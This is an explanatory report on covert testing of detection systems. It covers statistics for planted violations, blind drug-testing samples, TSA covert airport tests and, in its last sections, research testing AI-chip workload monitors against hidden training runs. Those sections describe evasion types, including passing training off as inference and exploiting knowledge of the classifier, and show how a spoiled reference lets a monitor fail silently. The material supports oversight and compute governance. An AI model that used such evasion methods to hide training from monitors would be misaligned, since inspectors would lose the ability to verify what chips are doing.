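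Catching 16 of 20 planted violations gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94% for the detection rate. Even if real violations are as hard to find as planted ones, that range implies that anywhere from less than one to about six real violations were missed. The number of real violations found also depends on chance, which widens the range further.

When the system has found no real violations, the formula gives an estimate of zero. The regulator learns more by estimating how many could have escaped. If the system finds 80% of real violations, two would both escape only 4% of the time, so the regulator can be fairly sure there were fewer than two. If the system finds 40%, the regulator can be fairly sure only that there were fewer than six. These figures assume that each violation escapes or is caught independently of the others. That assumption fails if an operator has a method the system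 can't detect, because the operator could use it a hundred times without being caught.

Real violations discovered in other ways provide a check on the first estimate. Suppose whistleblowers report five, two of which the system had already found. That suggests a detection rate of 40% and about 20 real violations in total, with 12 missed by the system rather than two. Five cases are very few, and whistleblowers may notice the same blatant violations that the system does, which would make even 20 too low. Still, a gap that large would be a good reason to make the planted violations harder to detect.

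### Spreading the tests over sites

When the budget is limited, Lu advises spreading tests over many scenarios, even if their chances of success may differ. The overall success rate is then an average, and the rate for any particular scenario or site may be far from it.

Suppose a regulator tests ten data centres six times each. Nine catch every planted violation and the tenth catches three. The total is 57 out of 60, or 95%, with a confidence interval of 86% to 99%. A report that gave only this total would hide the site that missed half its tests, and an operator who knew which site it was would do the forbidden work there. The regulator also hasn't shown much about the other nine sites, because six catches out of six only support a catch rate of at least 61%.

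Averages can also mislead in real data, such as the drug test results of American nuclear workers, although these are results for workers, not detection rates. According to the NRC's *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2014*, 0.68% of the year's 166,590 tests ended in a violation, meaning a positive result, a tampered sample or a refusal. Two construction sites carried out 8.7% of the tests but had 26% of the violations. Their violation rate was 2.0%, compared with 0.55% everywhere else.

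To show a 90% detection rate at each of ten sites, a regulator would need at least 290 tests. Finding a very bad site takes far fewer. A site that catches half of all violations has a 97% chance of missing at least one violation in five tests, and a site whose detector doesn't work will fail the first test. A regulator could therefore run five tests at every site and use the rest of its budget for more tests at the sites that missed any. One miss isn't enough to conclude that a site is bad, because even if all ten sites catch 95% of violations, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will miss something in those first 50 tests.

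Testing high-risk sites more often makes sense, but every site should have some chance of a test. Otherwise an operator who learned the pattern could commit breaches at the sites that are never tested. The same applies to types of breach. A regulator can combine results from sites that share the equipment, staff and procedures being tested, as long as it also looks at each site's results separately.

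### Quotas in workplace drug testing

American rules on workplace drug testing set quotas for covert tests. Employers send workers' urine to laboratories certified by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Under some of the rules, they must also send blind samples with known contents.

HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2023) require each federal agency to send blind samples equal to at least 3% of its workers' samples, up to 400 a year. About 75% of the blind samples must be drug-free, 15% must contain drugs, and the other 10% must imitate attempts to cheat, with either a chemical added to the urine or a substitute for it.

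A percentage is a poor way to set the number of tests, because the strength of the evidence depends on how many tests there are, not their share of the total. An agency with 1,000 workers' samples a year has to send 30 blind samples, of which only four or five contain drugs. If the laboratory finds the drugs in all five, that supports a detection rate of at least 55%. An agency that reaches the limit of 400 blind samples sends 60 with drugs, and finding the drugs in all of them supports a rate of at least 95%. Small agencies that use the same laboratory could get a similar result by combining their figures, because their blind samples test the same staff and machines.

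The rules for nuclear sites avoid part of this problem by setting a minimum number. Each quarter, a site must send blind samples equal to 1% of its workers' samples or ten samples, whichever is greater, according to the copy of the rules on the legal website FindLaw. Only about 10% of the blind samples are drug-free, so a site that sends ten a quarter gives the laboratory about 36 samples a year, out of 40, with something to find. If the laboratory finds them all, the site can claim a detection rate of at least 92%. A federal agency would need to send 144 blind samples to include 36 of that kind. The nuclear rules also call for some samples with drug levels closer to the cutoff, where misses are more likely. They are therefore better designed to expose misses than the federal agencies' mix, which mainly checks that laboratories don't accuse innocent people.

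### Why the Transportation Department stopped

The Department of Transportation, whose rules cover airline pilots, truck drivers and other workers in safety-sensitive jobs, required blind samples from the start of its programme in 1988. It cut the quota from 3% to 1% and then ended it on 1 January 2018. The department's *Procedures for Transportation Workplace Drug and Alcohol Testing Programs* (2017) explains that blind samples had not produced one false positive in more than 25 years. HHS was already inspecting the laboratories and sending them declared test samples every quarter, and a worker who disputed a result could have a second portion of the same sample tested. The department concluded that blind samples were an unnecessary expense.

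Of the 25 comments on the proposal, 15 supported it and 10 opposed it. Some opponents pointed out that the department had not addressed false negatives, in which a laboratory misses drugs that are present. The department called the concern speculative because nobody had supplied data. It added that if blind samples did produce false negatives, the samples might have been badly made or employers might have used them after they expired.

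The department had a reasonable case that laboratories were not falsely accusing workers, but its evidence didn't show how often they missed drugs. A drug-free sample can't reveal a false negative, and the right to a second test doesn't help, because a worker who took drugs and passed has no reason to ask for one. The declared samples do measure misses, but laboratories may take more care with those, as they did in 1981. The certification standard is also more lenient about misses. Under the 2023 guidelines, a certified laboratory must have no false positives on declared samples, but it meets the overall standard for finding drugs if it gets 90% of them right over two rounds.

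The nuclear programme uses laboratories with the same certificate, and its blind samples were still turning up faults when the Transportation Department saw little use for such samples. In 2013 the NRC received 15 reports of errors in drug and alcohol testing, and 13 of them concerned the preparation or analysis of blind samples. In 2014 it received five reports, which involved faulty equipment, human error and procedural problems. The NRC summary doesn't separate missed drugs from false positives, so these figures can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

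The department was right that the samples can be at fault. Paul Harris, who managed the NRC's drug-testing programme, wrote in an email that many of the reports ended without an explanation because the supplier said one thing about a sample, the laboratory said another and a second laboratory disagreed with both. As with Houston's contaminated drugs, the remedy is to check the samples beforehand, preferably at an independent laboratory. Dropping the tests ends the disputes without showing which side was right.

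### When a test never fails

A long run of passes makes further tests less useful for estimating a detection rate. After 299 catches in a row, the 300th hardly changes the estimate. But a test also checks whether something has broken since the last one, and earlier passes are much less help in finding that out.

Suppose a system has gone 25 years without a breakdown, and that its tests would have caught any that occurred. We can then be 95% confident that the rate of breakdowns is below 3 ÷ 25 = 0.12 a year. That still allows up to a 70% chance of at least one breakdown in the next ten years (1 − e^(−1.2)). The true chance may be much lower, but 25 years without a breakdown is too short a record to establish that.

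The record is even less useful when the system changes. The rule that abolished blind samples for transport workers also required laboratories to test for four more opioids. Some opponents wanted to keep blind samples for that reason, and the department's reply did not address the point. This seems to me the strongest objection, since 25 years of results for cocaine and marijuana are little help in judging a new test for oxycodone. The department could have asked for 59 samples for each new drug, 236 in all, spread across the industry. If the laboratories had found the drug in every sample, that would have supported an average detection rate of 95% for each drug.

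It makes sense to stop a particular test if the violation it imitates no longer matters, or if the test is so easy that only a dead detector would fail it and another check would find that fault sooner. The money is then better spent on a harder or different test. A perfect record alone justifies testing less often, not stopping, with a return to the old rate after any miss or major change. If coverage is full, moving from a test every 30 days to one every 120 raises the average time a fault stays hidden from 15 days to 60. If the tests stop and nothing else can expose the fault, it stays hidden indefinitely.

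## Reading the results and repairing what failed

When a system misses a planted violation, someone has to find out why, repair the cause and check that the repair works. The longest public record of this work comes from American airports, where federal testers have tried for more than two decades to get imitation bombs and guns past screeners. Most of the detection rates are secret, but auditors have published a good deal about what TSA, the airport security agency, did after its screeners failed.

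### The first 20,000 tests

Between September 2002 and June 2007, TSA's Office of Inspection ran more than 20,000 covert tests, at every commercial airport the agency regulated. The tests could expose weaknesses, but GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) explains that even this many could not produce a national detection rate, because TSA had not picked the times and checkpoints at random. TSA officials said they didn't want airports to pass every test, since that would mean the tests were too easy.

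The testers made 43 recommendations, mostly about training and procedures, to the office that ran the screening. That office acted on 25 of them. For the other 18, it either did nothing or took steps not clearly connected to the recommendation, and it kept no systematic record of its reasons. Nobody ran follow-up covert tests to see whether the 25 changes had worked.

None of the 43 recommendations concerned equipment, perhaps partly because of the scoring rules. If a tester decided that a baggage machine had malfunctioned, the test counted as invalid. Officials said they didn't record equipment failures because the machine might have been working correctly and the imitation bomb badly made. That can happen, but a broken machine can also let a real bomb aboard. Testers could settle most such cases by running the item through a machine they know works.

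### 67 misses in 70

*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported on 1 June 2015 that screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests by the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG). The figure came from officials briefed on the secret results. WTVR's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons* (2015) reported that government officials had confirmed it to CNN. In one test, a metal detector sounded, but the officer who then patted the tester down missed the fake bomb taped to his back.

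Three catches in 70 is a detection rate of 4.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 12.0%. Even at the top of that range, screeners would miss about seven of every eight items, so the result is poor even allowing for the small number of tests. But the interval accounts only for chance, and would be too narrow if a few bad airports had produced most of the misses. Roth (2015), then the inspector general, largely ruled that out in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration’s Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*. He told senators that the results were consistent across all eight airports, which varied in size and included some with private screeners.

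TSA's standing objection to tests like these was that the testers were too skilled. In 2013 its then-administrator, John Pistole, called the agency's red-team members "super terrorists" who knew the screening rules exactly and could hide things better than any real attacker. Roth said the 2015 testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training. An auditor can still carry an item designed by an expert, but the testers' skill is unlikely to explain a 96% miss rate.

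The tests covered the checkpoint as a whole, so the score didn't measure how much each part contributed to the result. Roth blamed a combination of technology, procedures and human error. He said the failures had surprised neither his office nor TSA, whose own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

This time the department reacted quickly. Within 24 hours of receiving the preliminary results, the secretary, Jeh Johnson, summoned TSA's leaders and ordered a plan. After the news broke, he moved the agency's acting head to another job (Schneier, 2015, *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints*). TSA listed 22 major corrective actions. A year later, Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, told the Senate that 21 were still open, though he was satisfied with the agency's response and thought it much better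 than after earlier tests.

OIG tested the checkpoints again in 2017. Its one-paragraph public summary, *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (DHS OIG, 2017), reports weaknesses in screeners, equipment and procedures and makes eight recommendations, but gives no figures. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cites a source who said that the checkpoints had failed more than half the time and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

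The drop in the testers' success rate from 96% in 2015 to 80% in 2017 does not necessarily show progress. The number of tests in 2017 is secret, and they may have been easier or harder than those in 2015. If the testers ran only 20 tests in 2017 and got through 16 times, the interval for the detection rate would be 6% to 44%, which overlaps the interval for 2015. An agency that wants to know whether it has improved needs to repeat some of the same tests each time.

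### Two testing offices

TSA redesigned its own tests in 2016. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compares the two offices that ran them and finds one much better than the other.

The Office of Inspection tested people, machines and procedures together. It based its scenarios on current intelligence and simulated only attacks that would kill people. A computer chose the airports at random, and specialists built all the test items to the same design. For one scenario, a bomb in a carry-on bag, the office ran 280 tests at larger airports, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about six percentage points. Before testing began, it wrote down which results it would exclude, so that nobody could later improve a score by discarding embarrassing tests.

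Inspection generally avoided testing vulnerabilities it already understood well. This makes sense for finding new ones, but if no one else tests the old ones, a well-known weakness can persist for years.

The other office, Security Operations, tested only whether officers followed procedures. Its managers chose scenarios mainly by judging which steps officers tended to get wrong. They did not use TSA's risk assessment. The assessment for 2016 listed 20 attacks that could go through PreCheck lanes, where approved passengers keep their shoes on and leave laptops in their bags. Only one of the office's 30 scenarios for the following fiscal year used those lanes.

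Staff based at the airports ran most of these tests, and teams from headquarters repeated some of the scenarios as a check. GAO calculated detection rates from about 15,600 tests. In three consecutive six-month periods, checkpoint officers did better against the airport teams than against the headquarters teams, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit for considering the data reliable. The two sets of results agreed only for checked baggage. The officers passed every airport-run test that GAO's auditors watched, but they failed many tests run by headquarters.

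Some of the gap probably came from officers recognising local tests. At one airport the test coordinator stood at the checkpoint, and at another the testers used the same bag every time. Difficulty also varied, because about 80 airport teams built imitation bombs partly from materials they had bought themselves. Even so, TSA sent the airport teams' detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of performance.

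After each failure, the tester had to choose one of three causes: the officer didn't know what to do, lacked the skill to do it, or didn't think the step was important. Headquarters testers told GAO that they chose one by default after ruling out the other two. All three causes were faults in the officer, so choosing among them more carefully would not have revealed a bad scanner or an unworkable procedure.

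### Nine vulnerabilities

In 2015 TSA set up a central process for fixing weaknesses that no single office could fix alone. Inspection submitted nine weaknesses, three of them directly related to passenger or baggage screening. By September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them. One had closed after two years, but only because the office concerned had changed its own policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years, and three of these had waited four, five and seven months for TSA to put an office in charge.

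TSA said some repairs were complicated and that changes of leadership had caused delays. It had introduced temporary measures for some of the weaknesses whose cases were still open. But the process had no deadlines, and nobody was responsible for reporting stalled repairs. When GAO looked again in June 2019, TSA still hadn't closed any of the nine cases through the process, although it had added time limits for steps such as choosing an office to lead the work.

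TSA then reviewed its testing data and concluded that the results from both the airport and headquarters teams were too unreliable for national analysis. According to GAO's later notes on the agency's progress, TSA introduced a replacement in March 2020 called Index Testing, which measures detection rates for particular threats at selected airports over time. This is a better way to find out whether screening is improving, but outsiders can't tell because the rates remain secret.

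The inspector general's public summaries have changed little. In 2014, OIG found that about $550 million spent since 2009 had not improved checked baggage screening. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported weaknesses in screeners, procedures and equipment. The specific weaknesses may have differed, but the public summary doesn't describe them.

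### Why people miss rare things

Even a perfectly secret test of realistic difficulty can give a misleading score if it changes how often people see a violation. People are more likely to miss things they rarely encounter, a tendency psychologists call the prevalence effect.

*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Volunteers looked for tools in pictures that roughly resembled luggage X-rays, with overlapping, partly transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare.

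Wolfe's later experiments suggest that people can still tell a threat from a harmless object but demand more evidence before they call something a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a screener gives every bag a suspicion score. Harmless bags average 0 and dangerous ones 2.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. If she stops every bag that scores above 1.25, she catches 89% of the dangerous bags and stops 11% of the harmless ones. After months without a threat, she might stop only bags above 2. She would then catch 69% of the dangerous bags and stop 2% of the harmless ones. She can read an X-ray as well as before, so another course on what bombs look like would not address the problem. Testers can recognise this pattern only if they record false alarms as well as misses.

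Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff objected in 2007 that many of the misses in such experiments came from pressing the wrong button. People who press "no" hundreds of times in a row start to do it automatically, and when Fleck and Mitroff let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group then let volunteers correct their answers in a test with more realistic images of bags. The volunteers still missed many of the rare targets, so hasty button presses can't explain all the misses.

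The effect also occurs in trained screeners. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe and three colleagues tested 125 new TSA officers at the end of their training. The officers searched five sets of simulated bags. Threats were in 50% of the bags in the fourth set and at most 5% in each of the others. Officers detected a larger share of the threats in the fourth and fifth sets than in the first three. The improvement in the fifth set suggests that seeing frequent threats had made them readier to stop a bag.

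The fourth set was also the only one in which the officers learned whether each answer was right, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of feedback from that of frequency. The experiment was part of their final evaluation, when they had every reason to concentrate. At a real checkpoint, bombs are far rarer than one bag in 20 and an officer may be near the end of a long shift, so the effect could well be larger there.

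An exam in which half the bags contain a threat will therefore overstate how well a screener does at work. If the 2005 results carried over exactly, someone who scored 93% on the exam would catch 70% of threats when only one bag in a hundred contained one. A single covert test avoids most of this problem, because the screener has just looked at hundreds of harmless bags. A second test an hour later doesn't, because the first reminds everyone that threats exist. The Office of Inspection tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, mainly because word of the test would spread, but this also kept threats rare.

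Analysts who review alerts about AI chips may have the same problem if nearly every alert they see is false.

### Fake threats in the X-ray image

If threats are too rare, one remedy is to add artificial ones. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she sees a threat, and the machine then displays a message if the threat was artificial or if she missed an artificial one. Screeners know about the programme but not when an image will appear, so each image is a small covert test. The method costs almost nothing, and it can give a manager hundreds of results in the time it takes to arrange one physical test.

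The software tests only whether a person recognises a threat on a screen. It doesn't test whether the scanner produces a clear image of a real bomb, or whether an officer finds the bomb when she opens the bag. It would not have helped with the fake bomb on the tester's back in 2015, because that never went through an X-ray machine.

Inserted images may well improve vigilance because they make threats more common and provide immediate feedback, as in the fourth set of bags that Wolfe's officers searched. But the software adds far fewer threats than that set contained. If it adds a threat to one bag in 50, threats are still rare enough that laboratory volunteers miss many of them. Inserting far more would slow the queue, and screeners might assume that anything suspicious was artificial.

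A more serious doubt is whether practice with inserted threats helps screeners find other kinds. Hayward Godwin and colleagues found in 2010 that people searching X-ray images for two kinds of threat were worse at finding the rarer one. A screener who sees dozens of artificial handguns may become very good at finding handguns but no better at finding an unfamiliar bomb. Some screeners may also learn to recognize which threats were inserted, for example because an object lies at an angle that the bag's contents wouldn't allow.

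Rising scores on inserted images don't show that screeners have become more vigilant, because familiarity with the image library would also raise scores. Evidence about real objects is harder to obtain, partly because agencies keep the results of physical covert tests secret. An agency could test whether the images raise vigilance by randomly assigning lanes to receive many or few of them. After several months, testers would carry real objects that weren't in the library through both groups of lanes. If the images had raised vigilance, screeners in the lanes with many images would catch more of these objects. To have an 80% chance of finding an improvement in the detection rate from 50% to 70%, the agency would need about 93 physical tests in each group.

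### From a miss to a tested repair

TSA has used test results well at least once. In early 2016, Security Operations combined results from its own tests with those of the Office of Inspection and the inspector general, and found that X-ray operators had trouble judging certain kinds of object. TSA then tried having passengers at numerous airports take electronics larger than a mobile phone out of their bags, to give officers a clearer image. Detection improved, and by September 2018 the agency had introduced the procedure nationwide.

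The usual response to a missed test item is to retrain the person responsible. US law requires this for airport screening officers, who can't return to the task they failed until they complete the training. Retraining is reasonable if one officer misses what colleagues catch. But when officers at eight airports miss nearly everything, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as the scanner, the procedure or the pressure to keep the queue moving.

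To find the cause, testers can follow the planted item along the detection chain to the first link that failed. For an imitation bomb in a carry-on bag, the analysis might go like this.

| Link | Sign that it failed | Who should repair it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted item | Laboratory measurements show that it doesn't resemble a real bomb | The testers, who discard the result and rebuild the item |
| Sensor | The saved X-ray image doesn't show the item clearly | Maintenance staff if other machines show it, the manufacturer if none do |
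| Alarm | The image shows the item but the software didn't mark it | The software supplier |
| Human judgement | The officer looked at a clear image and let the bag through | Trainers, or the managers who set the workload |
| Investigation | The officer had the bag searched and the searcher found nothing | Whoever writes and teaches the search procedure |
| Sanction | The searcher found the item but nobody stopped the passenger | The checkpoint manager and the police |

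Testers have to save the evidence at the time of the test, including the image, the alarm log and the name of the officer at each position. Otherwise they will have to guess why the test failed, as the headquarters teams did when they chose a cause by default. Checking the steps after the first failure is also worthwhile. If an officer waved through a bag that the searcher would have cleared anyway, repairing only the first fault will not stop the next bomb.

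Each fault then needs one named person who has a deadline for fixing it and the power to spend money on the repair, and someone senior to take over if that person misses the deadline. TSA's process lacked most of this. In 2016 GAO had also found that the agency neither required airports to carry out recommendations from one of its testing programmes nor tracked whether they did.

The repair is finished when the system catches the violation it missed before. TSA sometimes retested a weakness after closing the case, but it should have retested first, because a failed retest would mean the repair wasn't finished.

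A few retests are enough to show that something has changed. If screeners caught 4.3% of planted items before the repair and the repair did nothing, they would catch two out of two only 0.2% of the time. Showing that the repaired system is good takes dozens of retests. The testers should also wait until the excitement over the original failure has died down, or they may only measure how alert people are in the week after a reprimand.

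Retests should include both the original item and a variant that exploits the same weakness in a different way, such as another shape on another part of the body. Officers who have just learned about a block of explosive taped to a man's back will check backs. If they catch 18 of 20 original items but only six of 20 variants, the training has taught them to pass the test without fixing the weakness in the pat-down. Some retests should be at sites that didn't fail the first time, because a fault in a shared procedure will affect those sites too.

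### A finding that the repairers could not read

In 2025 DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. OIG's covert testers found that the scanners couldn't screen shoes effectively, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat demands that TSA lift its "shoes-on" policy*. The department classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited it to 13 named people. They included three members of Congress and seven DHS employees, but none of TSA's leaders, whose agency would have to fix any problem.

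CBS News' *A security warning, buried* uses internal letters to reconstruct what followed. The inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, issued the final report on 1 November 2025, and the department had 90 days to say whether it agreed and what it would do. Cuffari repeatedly asked the department to let him discuss the finding with TSA. On 4 March 2026 he wrote that he had received no evidence of any corrective action. The recommendations remained open, although Kristi Noem, then the secretary, had told Congress that the department had implemented all of them. In April, Senator Tammy Duckworth called for an end to the policy.

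Spokespeople for DHS and TSA called the inspector general's account misleading. They said the department had taken all the recommended steps and cited more than 1,000 red-team tests to show that the new policy had not made airports less safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. The total number of tests isn't enough to rebut the finding. The department would also need to show how many tests involved something hidden in a shoe, and how many of those the screeners caught.

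Hiding a weakness from attackers is a good reason to restrict a finding, but the people who have to fix the weakness still need to know about it. Whoever restricts the finding should first check that someone with the power to order the repair will be allowed to read it.

### Should the public see the failure rates?

Passengers pay for screening and bear the risk when it fails, so they have a claim to know how well it works. Publicity may also force an agency to act. OIG's public summary of its 2014 baggage tests was three paragraphs long, and the office reported weaknesses in the same area eight years later. In 2015, newspapers reported that screening had failed in 67 of 70 tests, and TSA's acting head lost his post.

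The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Johnson had already ordered a plan when the story appeared, and most of the corrective actions were still open a year later. Publicity may have sped up the change of leadership but done little to advance the repairs.

Publishing test results also gives attackers information that an agency can't take back. Someone considering an attack would learn from a 4% detection rate that they would very likely get through, and could act long before new scanners arrived. Deterrence depends on what attackers believe, so a weak checkpoint still provides some protection if they think it is strong. Even Roth, who publicly accused TSA of ignoring his office's findings for years, said the agency was justified in classifying his test results.

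Publishing a rate can also corrupt the tests, because once outsiders treat the rate as a grade, the staff who run the tests have a reason to make them easier. TSA's airport teams produced inflated rates even though only officials saw them.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the regulator publishes the failure rate but withholds the methods used in the tests. An attacker gains most from knowing which item got through, where it was hidden and at which airport. The public can judge an agency without those details. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already reports how many mock attacks succeeded each year without explaining how they succeeded.

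A regulator could publish the number of tests at each level of difficulty and the detection rate with its uncertainty interval, using only results from testers who don't answer to the people they test. It could delay the figures for a fixed period, perhaps a year, to allow time for repairs. The period has to end even if the repairs are incomplete, because an agency that can wait until it has fixed everything has less reason to hurry. If the detection rate is still so low that publishing it would encourage an attack, the regulator could withhold it and publish the number of unrepaired faults and the age of the oldest. Legislators could then ask why a fault has gone unrepaired for two and a half years, without the regulator having released much that would help an attacker.

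## Testing workload monitors with planted training runs

To test a workload monitor, someone can train an AI model on a chip whose operator has declared only other work, and see whether an alarm goes off. Several research groups did this in 2026. They played both the operator and the inspector, so their results show how well the sensors and software work, but little about how people would respond to an alarm. Some of the monitors caught nearly all the hidden training. One experiment also showed that a broken monitor can pass a test if the planted violation is too easy to spot.

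Monitors can detect training because it involves steps that inference doesn't. During inference, data moves through the model in one direction, called a forward pass, to produce an answer. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the model and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. An update then makes the adjustments, and the cycle repeats. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that the update was easiest to recognise, because the chip draws less power during it than during the steps around it.

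### One chip and 188 hidden episodes

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The imagined operator controls all the software on the chip but can't touch the probe. Part of the recording was declared work, which the operator has told the inspectors about. This consisted of answering prompts with a small language model and sitting idle. The rest was non-AI computing and training, with some of the training undisguised and some disguised in five broad ways.

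Most workload monitors are classifiers fitted to labelled examples of training and of other work. Kimpson fitted this monitor only to declared work, so it needs no examples of cheating. It divides the current into overlapping five-second windows and scores each one by how much it differs from recordings of declared work. Kimpson set the threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold.

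On the test day, Kimpson hid 192 training episodes, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut off four of them, and the monitor detected the other 188 with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. By the formula for a perfect record, this result supports a detection rate of at least 98.4%. Excluding the 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already on lowers that minimum to 97.9%.

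However, the formula assumes independent tests, and all 188 episodes used the same broad type of evasion, on the same chip and the same day. The only results for the other four types come from recordings made while Kimpson was still developing the method. In those recordings, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training.

The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, spent only 28.5 minutes writing answers, and spent no time reading prompts. The monitor raised no alarms during those 28.5 minutes, but such a short test can't rule out an alarm rate as high as 6.3 an hour, or about 150 a day. We therefore don't know how often this monitor would disturb the operator of a busy chip.

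An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor was also in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip did undeclared work unrelated to AI, and it flagged training that discarded every update just as it flagged training that kept them. Testers can therefore plant a training run that discards its updates, so that the test doesn't produce a model the rules forbid.

### Loud and silent failures

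Kimpson then deliberately spoiled the reference, the set of recordings of declared work on which the monitor depends. One part of the reference, the fitting recordings, defines normal work, and the other, the threshold recordings, determines how unusual a window has to be before the monitor flags it.

When both parts contained only answer-writing, the monitor raised false alarms on permitted work. Its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle. It also flagged every window of the training that ran alongside inference, so a tester who counted only detections would have given it a perfect score. Inspectors would soon stop trusting a monitor with so many false alarms.

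Kimpson produced a silent failure by adding idle time to the recordings used to set the threshold but not to those used to fit the monitor. Because the fitting recordings contained nothing like the idle windows, those windows received very high scores, which raised the threshold above the scores of hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. An honest inspector could cause the same failure by forgetting to include one recording when fitting the monitor.

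Ordinary, undisguised training exposed this failure when Kimpson used it as a positive control, since the blind monitor flagged only 0.17% of the windows.

The same control did not expose another silent failure. Kimpson mixed a little undisguised training into the threshold recordings, 18 windows alongside 340 of declared work, which raised the threshold into the range of scores that training receives. The monitor then missed every window of the hidden run that most resembled declared work, and it flagged declared work even less often than before. It still flagged over 99.66% of ordinary training, so an inspector who relied on ordinary training as a control would have approved it.

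### Why an easy control can pass a broken monitor

An example with invented numbers shows how the two silent failures differ. Suppose declared work scores up to 50 on the monitor's scale, well-hidden training scores 60, and ordinary training scores 80. The monitor flags everything above its threshold.

| Threshold | Declared work (up to 50) | Hidden training (60) | Ordinary training (80) | Result of a test with ordinary training |
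|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | No alarm | Flagged | Flagged | Pass, correctly |
| 70 | No alarm | Missed | Flagged | Pass, wrongly |
| 90 | No alarm | Missed | Missed | Fail, correctly |

If the monitor flags a control that scores 80, the tester knows only that the threshold is below 80, so the monitor may still miss cheating that scores 60. A monitor that flags a control scoring 60 will also flag anything that scores higher. The control therefore has to resemble permitted work at least as closely as the cheating it stands for. Repeating the easy test with ordinary training doesn't help, because it will almost never reveal a fault that puts the threshold at 70, which is low enough to catch the control but too high to catch the cheating.

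The real margins were narrow. With a complete reference, the threshold was 0.629, and the lowest score from the best-hidden run was 0.658. Ordinary training scored a little higher, between about 0.66 and 0.71, but the difference separated the run the monitor missed from the control it flagged.

To find a control that is close enough, testers can run several candidates past a monitor whose reference they trust and compare the scores. They should record each run's score as well as whether the monitor flagged it. If a control scored 0.03 above the threshold in January and 0.01 above it in June, the threshold may be drifting, and the testers can investigate before the monitor misses anything. Scores from before and after the monitor is refitted are not comparable.

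A close control isn't always more revealing, though. Kimpson also added undisguised training to the fitting recordings. When it made up 7% of them, the monitor flagged none of an ordinary run that adjusted the whole model, but still flagged all of a run that used LoRA, a lighter method that trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The monitor's median detection of the best-hidden run did not reach zero until training made up 60% of the fitting recordings.

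In this case, ordinary training could have exposed the fault while the closer control still passed. Adding training to the recordings used to fit the monitor changes the scores themselves, so the picture with a moving threshold doesn't apply. A regulator therefore needs a small set of controls, including a full training run, a lighter one and at least one run that is hard to tell from declared work.

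Preventing the fault is better still. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings, so that the operator can't train a model during them, and that the recordings span several days. In a rough check, a monitor using a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days, compared with 11% in the rest of that session. Inspectors should also test the monitor with permitted work that is missing from the reference, since such work will usually cause false alarms.

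### Evasions the monitor has seen before

Kimpson's monitor never learns from examples of cheating. Classifiers do, and the way their designers improve them affects how testers should read the results.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses once-a-second readings NVIDIA chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. They collected about 117 hours of these readings from nine chip models, ranging from a laptop GPU to recent data-centre processors. The classifier was right about 98.2% of the time across the whole collection.

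Its false alarm rate was 3.06%. A chip that runs all day produces 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, so an honest operator would have about 88 windows flagged per chip per day. A regulator could not investigate each one, and would need a rule like Kimpson's that requires several suspicious windows in a row.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds of attack and defence. In each round they invented new ways to disguise training, tried them on the existing classifier, and refitted it with the new examples. They also left out each type of evasion in turn, fitted the classifier with the others included, and measured how well it did against the omitted type.

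| Round | Broad type of evasion | Detected before refitting | Detected after refitting on that type | Detected when only other types were in the fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining methods | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
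| 4, several chips | Spreading the training out | 71–100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

After refitting, the classifier caught every evasion it had examples of, but the last column is a better guide to how it would perform when an operator tries something new. On average, it detected 95.2% of unfamiliar evasions designed without knowledge of how it works, and 92.2% of all unfamiliar evasions, including those designed with that knowledge. Detection rates fell below 90% for five of the 20 types.

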